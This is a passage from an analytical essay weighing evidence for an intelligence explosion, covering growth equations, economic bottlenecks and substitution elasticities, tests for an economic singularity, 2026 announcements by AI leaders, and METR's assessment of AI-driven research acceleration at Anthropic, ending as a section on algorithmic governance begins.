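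The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, but even a perfect measurement of it would not determine how quickly, because that depends on the difference between λ and β. Suppose the ratio is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the explosion reaches infinity after about seven and a half years. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, it takes two years and eight months.

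Evidence that progress is speeding up has a similar weakness, since AI systems need not have caused the speedup. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years it covered as in the two years before. The change came in about April 2024, when developers were turning to reasoning models and relying more on reinforcement learning. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers a later jump in Anthropic's results and offers several explanations, including that the company was catching up or had trained an unusually large model. Todd doubts that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as productive, the explanation that would point to a feedback loop.

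If software efficiency is improving at an increasing rate, Ho and Whitfill's formula underestimates λ/β, because it assumes a steady rate. A rising capability score is much weaker evidence that the formula's value is too low, because the score also reflects increases in computing power.

All these estimates also describe the past. λ might exceed β today and fall below it after ten more doublings, once researchers have found the easier improvements. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that, unless the form of the growth equation is known, no measurement over a limited range can show whether the curve would eventually reach infinity. A regulator should therefore treat a λ/β above 1 as a warning about the next few years, not as grounds for forecasting unlimited growth.

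### Rapid progress without an explosion

Even if λ always exceeded β, A might not become infinite in finite time, as Jones's equation suggests it would. The equation treats progress as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds, and each round takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the "generation time". If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date, so A stays finite however much each round adds. Changing the software tools around a model may take seconds and training a new model may take months, while developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

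In the case where λ−β is 0.2, the fourteenth doubling takes about a month, and later ones would take less. But suppose every round takes at least a month and can at most double the software's efficiency. Growth then stops accelerating after a little over three years and continues at one doubling a month. There is no singularity in the mathematical sense, but the software is already about 8,000 times as efficient when the acceleration stops.

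*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. Thorstad's arguments count much less against this weaker claim, because they concern growth that continues over many orders of magnitude.

The claim can be true even when λ is less than β. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every six months, and that automating the research makes progress ten times faster at first. The first doubling then takes about 18 days. If λ−β is −0.2, diminishing returns slow progress, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Software efficiency still improves a thousandfold in about a year, compared with fourfold at the old pace, and each of the first 17 doublings takes less than six months.

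For a government, the slowdown might make little practical difference at first. If officials took four years to write a rule, software efficiency would have risen about 350,000-fold by the time the rule came into force, assuming there was that much room for improvement. At the old pace, it would have risen 256-fold.

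## Bottlenecks, physical limits and the economic record

A 350,000-fold gain in software efficiency can produce a much smaller improvement in the work that uses the software. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other ten days remain, perhaps because cells need time to grow or a committee has to meet, so the project is only ten times as fast, and improving the AI further would save no more time.

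In computer engineering, Amdahl's law describes how the part of a task that is not sped up limits the speed of the whole. If machines do a share s of the work instantly, the whole goes 1/(1 − s) times faster, which is twice as fast at 50% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Thorstad's warning about bottlenecks rests on this arithmetic. The speed-up is limited but could still be large, since a tenfold gain would fit a decade of research into a year.

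### How easily one input replaces another

The example assumes that extra fast work cannot make up for the slow work. Sometimes it can, as when a laboratory runs a good simulation and skips some of the cell cultures. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. A standard equation for output Y from two inputs, X and Z, is:

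Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a sets how much X matters. In the research project, a is 0.9 and σ is 0.5. The table shows how much faster the project would go if the slow part never sped up, for other values of σ.

| Speed of the automated 90% | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 times faster | 9.9 | 501 | 816 |
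| Instant | 10 | no limit | no limit |

The slow input limits the overall gain from automation only when σ, the elasticity of substitution between that input and the automated work, is below 1. Results for σ below, at and above 1 look fairly similar while the automated work is only ten times faster, so experience with modest speed-ups is a poor guide to the effects of large ones.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They treat output as a combination of many tasks with σ below 1, so the "weak links" hold back the rest. For example, machines made food cheap, but people did not eat enough more to compensate, so farming shrank as a share of the economy and activities with slower productivity growth came to dominate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Computing speeds have risen about a hundred-billionfold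 since the Second World War, yet economic growth is no faster.

In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still receive about two thirds of all income even when machines do almost every task, because only people can do the rest. This is a good explanation of how two centuries of automation could pass without a singularity.

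The same model also produces singularities. If machines do every research task and new ideas do not become too hard to find, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Automating half the tasks in production and half in research can be enough if σ equals 1, but every essential task must be automated if σ is below 1. Aghion and his co-authors add a commercial obstacle: when machines make each invention obsolete almost at once, companies have little reason to pay for the part of research that still needs people.

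The value of σ therefore matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put it well below 1 and fit their model to US history. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. They compiled their record of which tasks machines took over, and when, by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

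In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI developers' forecasts to this emphasis on weak links. In all the history economists draw on, some tasks were beyond any machine. That history is good evidence of how an economy behaves while such tasks remain, but it cannot show whether AI will be able to do them all.

### Computing power for experiments

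Automated researchers would still have to share a fixed stock of computing power. Sceptics argue that these researchers would eventually have to test their ideas in large experiments, so a software explosion would stall for lack of chips. Others reply that more thought can replace some experiments, because careful researchers choose better ones and learn a lot from small ones.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) frame the dispute as a question about the value of σ. If σ is above 1, software progress explodes when λ exceeds β, the condition given in the previous section. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, and progress explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. With a negative β, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and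 Wu find implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, a measure of how easily researchers and computing power replace each other, using 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of about 2.6, which suggests that the two replace each other easily. But the companies' models also grew, and so did the cost of an experiment close to the size of the latest model. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

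Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing for research, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run, yet the estimate of zero is meant to measure the effect of changes in that number. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong".

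Showing that σ is below 1 would establish that computing power is a bottleneck, but showing that it is a tight one is much harder. Suppose computing makes up two thirds of research costs, the share used in the previous section. With unlimited AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips, research effort could rise at most 1.5-fold if σ is 0.5, fivefold if it is 0.8 and 38-fold if it is 0.9. A 1.5-fold rise would be easy to miss, while a 38-fold rise could fit ten years of research into a few months.

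Better algorithms also let a company do more with the same chips. If it halves the computation needed to train a given model, it can run twice as many experiments of that size. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same advance also lets the company get more out of the computing power behind the largest models. If experiments have to keep pace with those models, the company can run no more of them than before.

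Developers could get around this bottleneck by learning about large models from small experiments. A company that could extrapolate reliably from experiments at a thousandth of full size could run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. But this gain would come only once. To escape the bottleneck for good, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating or at choosing experiments, an ability that evaluators have begun to measure.

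*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways better software gets more out of a fixed stock of chips: each chip does more research work, and AI takes over tasks that only people could do before. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it does not answer sceptics who see that as a bottleneck.

Training also takes time. If a new model takes four months and the training run accounts for three of them, doing everything else instantly makes the cycle only a third faster. The reply about algorithms is stronger here, because software six times as efficient could bring a 90-day run to the same capability in 15 days. Developers have tended to use such savings to train better models rather than to shorten runs, but they could shorten runs if speed mattered more.

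### Chips, electricity and the laws of physics

Once software had exhausted the gains available on existing chips, further progress would require more chips. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt costs about $41 billion. He expects US developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, and the whole programme, including later projects, to cost about 3.6% of GDP a year. In his view, reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites have become as important to the expansion as better models and chips. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that demand from the expansion has already raised the price of memory chips.

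These are delays and costs, and money can shorten some of the delays. The case against an intelligence explosion usually assumes a fixed stock of chips, so construction on this scale weakens it in that respect.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further and predicts an "industrial explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up physical production too. Its model of research gives thinking a weight of 70% and physical inputs 30%, and sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, to 1. A thousandfold increase in thinking raises research effort about 126-fold. If σ were 0.5, the same increase would raise it only 3.3-fold. The 70% comes from data on research spending, but those data do not establish the value of σ, which affects the result more.

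Some steps in production have little room for improvement, however skilled the engineer. The best gas-fired power stations turn a little over 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so nobody can double their efficiency. Aghion and colleagues use power stations to illustrate how natural laws could restrain growth even after a superintelligence arrived. Producing more electricity would still be possible, but it would require building more power stations.

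Computation could still become much more energy-efficient before reaching its physical limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per low-precision operation. If each operation erases about a thousand bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum, which leaves room for about 18 doublings of efficiency. At one doubling every two and a half years, that would take about 45 years.

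The estimate is rough, and ordinary transistors may stop improving long before then. But a computer that avoided erasing information could in principle beat the limit, and better software gets more out of each operation. Physics rules out infinite computing power on Earth but allows an enormous increase.

### Tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of a singularity in US economic data. He stressed that "the economy does not run on bits alone", so cheap computing leads to explosive growth only if information can readily replace other inputs or goods. In a simulation with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and information technology improving by 10% a year, the growth rate exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

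In a later draft, Nordhaus applied six tests to data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of them, with results as of 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
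| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked |

Nordhaus counted economic growth above 20% a year as a singularity. He extended the two trends that pointed toward one, which put it about a century away, and concluded that it was not near.

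The Stanford group follows 12 indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. It rates two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong ratings are weaker than they sound, because both trends were already rising before the present AI boom and the group deliberately counts an old trend that continues as evidence.

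The group also dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output. It is unclear which way the ratio should move, so a negative result is weak evidence against a singularity. Companies might first accumulate machines that add little to output, which would raise the ratio. But in an economy run on self-reproducing machines, each unit of capital would probably produce more, which would lower it.

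Productivity growth is the most direct of these signs, and its record so far gives the hypothesis little support. In Nordhaus's figures, it peaked in the 1950s and averaged about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. The economist Robert Gordon argues that growth slowed because inventions such as electricity, running water and the car changed daily life in ways that could happen only once, and computers gave growth a smaller and briefer lift. His history is good evidence that an impressive technology need not produce fast growth. It is less informative about an economy in which machines do the inventing, because people did the inventing throughout the period he studied.

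### Hanson's growth modes

Estimates of world output over the much longer span of two million years support the opposite conclusion. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted them with three periods of steady exponential growth.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
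| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The last doubling time is the model's projection for after the industrial transition is complete. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years. If another transition sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double every one to two and a half weeks.

The forecast is based on two jumps, plus a third that Hanson infers from the growth of animal brains. A rival model in the same paper fits the data almost as well, but its estimates of the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's dates for the transition are even less precise, ranging from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120. He also had to infer most early output from population estimates. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* considers such data so bad that sophisticated mathematics may be no more useful than verbal argument.

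An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would also meet physical limits almost at once. If its energy use rose in step with output, within about seven months it would need as much power as Earth receives in sunlight. Hanson expected growth to reach fundamental limits within a few decades at most. His history of growth is a reason not to treat today's rate as permanent, but it cannot support a forecast that the economy will double in a matter of weeks.

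### The effect on output in 2026

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the AI boom's effect on the US economy by the third quarter of 2026. By this estimate, building and equipping data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to US output.

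Furman's estimate measures what people spend because of AI and deliberately excludes what AI helps them produce. He also sees signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also think the effect on productivity has been small so far, and note that most firms use AI little or not at all. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of productivity that removes the effect of working people and equipment harder. On that measure, productivity rose just 0.07% in the year to early 2026, although output per hour rose about 2.5%.

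These figures count against any claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but they are a weak guide to its future effects, because bottlenecks delay most of the gain until the last tasks are automated. If machines took over another tenth of the 100-day project each year, the project would go only twice as fast after five years and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year the limit would disappear. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly expects growth to accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

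Hanson's simulated transition is more abrupt. In its first noticeable year, the growth rate rises by 6%, for example from 4% to 4.24%. Within six years of that barely measurable change, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Forecasts for the near future differ just as widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes one future in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030, and another in which growth reaches 15% a year. The scenarios differ mainly in how much cognitive work AI takes over, which cannot be inferred from output figures for 2026. A small effect today is not evidence for the faster scenario either, because technologies that never became transformative also had small effects at first.

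GDP may be an especially poor indicator of danger from AI. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may make the harms arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can stop the whole chain. An AI system that was superhuman only at programming might add little to output, yet someone could use it to break into the financial system.

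## What would show that a singularity has begun

In 2026, when AI's measured effect on the economy was still small, several technology leaders announced that the singularity had arrived or was close, though they did not all mean the same thing by it. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) lists Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe.

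| Speaker and date | Words | Closest sense | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Intelligence explosion | AI already helps people do AI research |
| Musk, January 2026 | "we have entered the singularity" | Unclear | None reported |
| Altman, July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Intelligence explosion, as the press understood it | Almost none |
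| The Collisons, August 2026 | the world "had entered the singularity" on 1 January | Accelerating change | Growth in new businesses |
| Clark, 17 October 2026 | "The singularity is here" | Accelerating change | AI's work in coding and science |
| Hassabis, by November 2026 | "in the foothills of the singularity" | Unclear | None reported |
| Altman, December 2026 | "on the eve of the singularity" | Prediction horizon | Smarter models are hard to predict |

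Altman has changed what he means by "singularity". In his 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, he called AI's contribution to AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) reports that he expected a gradual transformation in which each new ability soon became routine. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interprets his July statement to mean that AI can now improve itself. However, the words it quotes don't define the term and say only that he and his colleagues were living through something they used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way".

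If the singularity had begun by July, it could not still be approaching in December, unless the word had changed its meaning. Altman's December remark was mostly about prediction. He said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Yet in the same interview he predicted the end of the common cold, much as Vinge had described a world he considered impossible to model. Altman also said that GDP might fall while people's lives improved greatly. If so, economic growth could not serve as one of the few public tests of the singularity, because weak growth would not count against it.

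The Collisons called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", but Kahn reports rapid growth at their company, Stripe. The number of firms founded through its incorporation service had more than doubled since January. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, and the median new customer earned 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. Kahn also cites an analysis of census data in which one-person firms rose 20% from 2025, while the formation of larger firms hardly changed. AI tools probably explain part of this, but people who lose their jobs and start consulting also add to the number of one-person firms.

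Clark (2026) made the fullest case, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477*, he describes the singularity as a drastic, AI-driven increase in the pace of science and technology that people find hard to keep up with. He quotes Vinge's line about discarding our models, but he also makes forecasts and urges foresight, so he cannot mean that nobody can see ahead. His evidence is that AI systems code better than most engineers, propose solutions to old mathematical problems, help design viruses and operate laboratory equipment.

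These examples show what AI can do, but they do not measure the pace of science. Clark tells his audience to expect that pace to increase "in the coming years", so by his own definition the singularity has begun only if that increase happens.

### A test for each sense

Accelerating change requires a rising growth rate, but the combined growth rate of several companies can rise even if none of them is growing faster than before. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The rate rose at least partly because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, made up an increasing share of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year.

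Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

An intelligence explosion requires AI to make equal proportional gains arrive at ever shorter intervals. If a gain that used to take twelve months takes six, and the next ones also take six, growth is still exponential, but at a faster rate. In an explosion, the next gain might take three months and the one after that even less. People must also eventually stop doing any of the research, because whatever they still do limits its speed.

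Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the automation of AI research and development through records that companies could keep, such as the number of researchers, the share of research spending that goes on capital, and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. They recommend combining several measures because none is reliable alone. For example, the number of researchers at a company could fall just because it ran short of money.

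If a singularity is a prediction horizon, well-informed people's forecasts would have to fail even over short periods to show that it has begun. The errors should also go in both directions, because forecasters who always expect too little can correct for this by raising their next estimate.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The best evidence of a rising growth rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Steady exponential improvement in AI's inputs tends to produce a roughly straight line on this kind of index, so a steeper line suggests the growth rate has risen.

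The score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

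Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the faster rate but explains how someone could doubt it. A single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no other change of pace, could explain the pattern in the company's public models. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test those models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. That guess is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than the 1.9 figure, but it is harder to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

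In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that research labour must speed up about tenfold for the pace of AI progress to double. Progress comes from more training compute and better software. If each used to contribute half, and growth in compute has not changed, software must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if it matters as much as their labour, tripling the pace of software progress takes a ninefold speed-up in labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold to allow for ideas becoming harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

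The match does not show which model is right, because other assumptions also give figures inside METR's range. Without the allowance for harder ideas, a twelvefold speed-up in labour would make overall progress 2.2 times as fast. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, the result is 1.6.

Staff may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that the latest model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Counts of code are also an unreliable measure. Anthropic's engineers were merging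 eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Thomas Kwa argues that this need not mean eight times as much research. When code becomes easier to produce, people also write it for ideas that were not worth testing before.

Even if the growth rate did double, the public evidence shows only one change of pace, and an explosion needs several. Anthropic reports a similar change in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. The company illustrates the trend with three of its own models, released about a year apart, which completed tasks of about four minutes, an hour and a half, and twelve hours. Task length grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so the doubling time for these models lengthened from 2.7 months to four. They are therefore a poor illustration of acceleration, though three models are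 too few to overturn the broader trend.

Some unpublished evidence may be stronger. *AI's great divergence* (Basu, 2026) reports that METR reviewed confidential material suggesting that the acceleration itself may be speeding up. That is what the test requires, but only the company and METR can assess the material.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also becoming harder. METR could say only that one model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because its test tasks were not much longer than that. A possible alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training and has no maximum score. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning,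 the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The loss would therefore not show an acceleration that came from that stage.

### How much of the research AI does

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes an estimate of how much model development the company's own AI performs. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. That figure is for August, up from below 1% in February.

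IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into a hierarchy, with 378 task types at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, which has rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5. Over 90% of Anthropic's work involved at least collaboration with Claude, but none of it was fully autonomous.

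The company's own figures therefore do not meet the test of research without people. The rise in six months is still remarkable, although one Claude model was judging work done by others. The share of tasks Claude does also does not translate directly into speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. For it to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from the work that people and Claude share.

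Work done by AI agents needs human attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, staff have built monitoring tools that reduce the reading but keep people involved.

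How well AI does research depends heavily on how much of the problem people have already defined. When Anthropic asked its models to make a small training program run faster, their average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

In another experiment, agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the researchers, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

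Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and showed Claude models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64%of the time.

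The percentages overstate the models' ability, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. A model could win most of these comparisons and still choose worse than people over a whole project. The rise in the percentages across models is more informative, because every model faced the same kind of moment, though a Claude model again judged the comparisons.

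That rise gives some reason to doubt the common view that research judgement will remain a human speciality. If the rise continued, it would also ease the computing bottleneck, because a system that chooses better experiments needs fewer chips. But picking the next step is only a small part of judgement. Anthropic says that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals, and that people are still better at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust.

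The company argues that this may not slow progress much. Major new ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could greatly speed up research without good judgement of its own, but people would still have to set the direction.

### Proofs and forecasts

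AI has progressed more dramatically in mathematics than in AI research. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to understand them. The papers address some of the field's most famous conjectures. In his lecture that month, Clark said AI had helped to propose solutions to several problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. He said AI systems supplied the core insights in many cases.

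The proofs are strong evidence for Clark's claim that AI now works at the frontier of science. They also fit the expectation that AI would advance fastest where there is a clear test for right answers. But they do not establish a growth rate, because mathematical progress has no unit and some of the burst comes from clearing a backlog. They also do not show machines designing better machines, as Good described, since a theorem about fluid flow does not help anyone train a better model.

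A sudden run of famous proofs might instead suggest that forecasting has broken down. The clearest failed forecast concerns the pace of AI research. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then predicted that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, earlier than it had previously forecast. Basu attributes the change largely to METR's findings.

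These errors are all in one direction, and some people did better. Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has also held up better than many people expected. In any fast-moving field, it is normal for forecasters to disagree and for some of them to be right. The evidence so far supports Vinge's mild version, in which the range of plausible outcomes widens, but does not show that prediction has become impossible.

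### Sceptics and commercial interests

Some sceptical replies address a different claim, that machines have become independent. Days after a security incident involving OpenAI's models, Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group argued that the singularity had not arrived. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, his reasons were that the models had not set their own goals and could not sustain themselves. None of the three senses of the singularity requires this independence. Progress could accelerate enormously even if every system followed its owner's instructions.

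The investor Ben Horowitz makes the more relevant objection that models have yet to meet four conditions for building improved successors (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026). The absence of fully autonomous work at Anthropic supports his conclusion, but it does not refute the claim that partial automation has already sped up research.

Nearly everyone who announced the singularity stands to gain from being believed. Altman, Musk and Hassabis lead companies that develop AI, and Stripe earns money from the new businesses the Collisons cite. Clark gave his lecture about a month before Anthropic's shares began trading, with the company expected to be worth over $1 trillion. But Horowitz's firm also invests in AI, so a financial interest in the technology does not determine what someone says about the singularity.

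An announcement that the singularity has begun is weaker evidence when the speaker has an interest in making it, though that interest does not make the claim false. Suppose an AI executive would announce the singularity with 90% probability if it had begun and 60% if it had not. Hearing the announcement should then raise the odds that it has begun only 1.5-fold. Several such announcements add less evidence than the same number of independent ones would, because the speakers follow the same news and one another.

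Interests matter more when they determine what outsiders can see. Anthropic decided which of METR's findings to withhold, and its reason, protecting information from competitors, was partly commercial. The withheld evidence may still be strong. METR took no payment and says it could share its main conclusions freely, and Mowshowitz reads its report as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. Anthropic also told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra describes this threshold as progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI, and thinks the company has already crossed it.

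The evidence available in early December 2026 meets only the test for accelerating change, and only provisionally, for AI capabilities at one company. Neither the economy nor science as a whole has shown a comparable rise in its measured growth rate. The Collisons' statement about the whole world therefore goes well beyond their evidence, and Clark's is better understood as a forecast. Altman's July statement is premature if he meant an intelligence explosion, because people still direct the research and the public record shows no series of shrinking intervals. A single year of faster progress also cannot show whether the returns to research are high enough for a runaway process.

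Progress over the next year could be better evidence of whether a singularity has begun than the announcements were. Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, so it makes what used to be a year's progress in about six months. If the same gain still takes six months at the end of 2027, the company's progress will still be exponential, but at a faster rate than before. If it takes three months or less, without a comparable increase in computing power, the case for an intelligence explosion will be much stronger.

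## Automated governance without superintelligence

Governments have let software make binding decisions for decades, and much of that software is simple. The effect of an intelligence explosion on automated governance would depend on where these systems get their power now.

### Rule by code

The word "algocracy" comes from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who studied Indian programmers working online for American companies. In *Global Labor* (2009), he argued that, with managers unable to watch the programmers from another continent, software did much of the organising. He contrasted algocracy, which governs through programs that determine what people can do, with two older systems: bureaucracy, which governs through rules and offices, and the market, which governs through prices. A city that wants fewer cars in its centre could fine drivers (bureaucracy), charge them (market), or install a bollard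 that sinks only for registered number plates (algocracy).

Aneesh's own example is a bank teller who fills in a form on a screen. It comes from an earlier article that P2P Foundation's *Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies* excerpts at length. The form does not let the teller type an address where the phone number goes, so nobody has to give an order or punish a mistake. Aneesh concludes that this kind of authority does not need people to accept it as legitimate.

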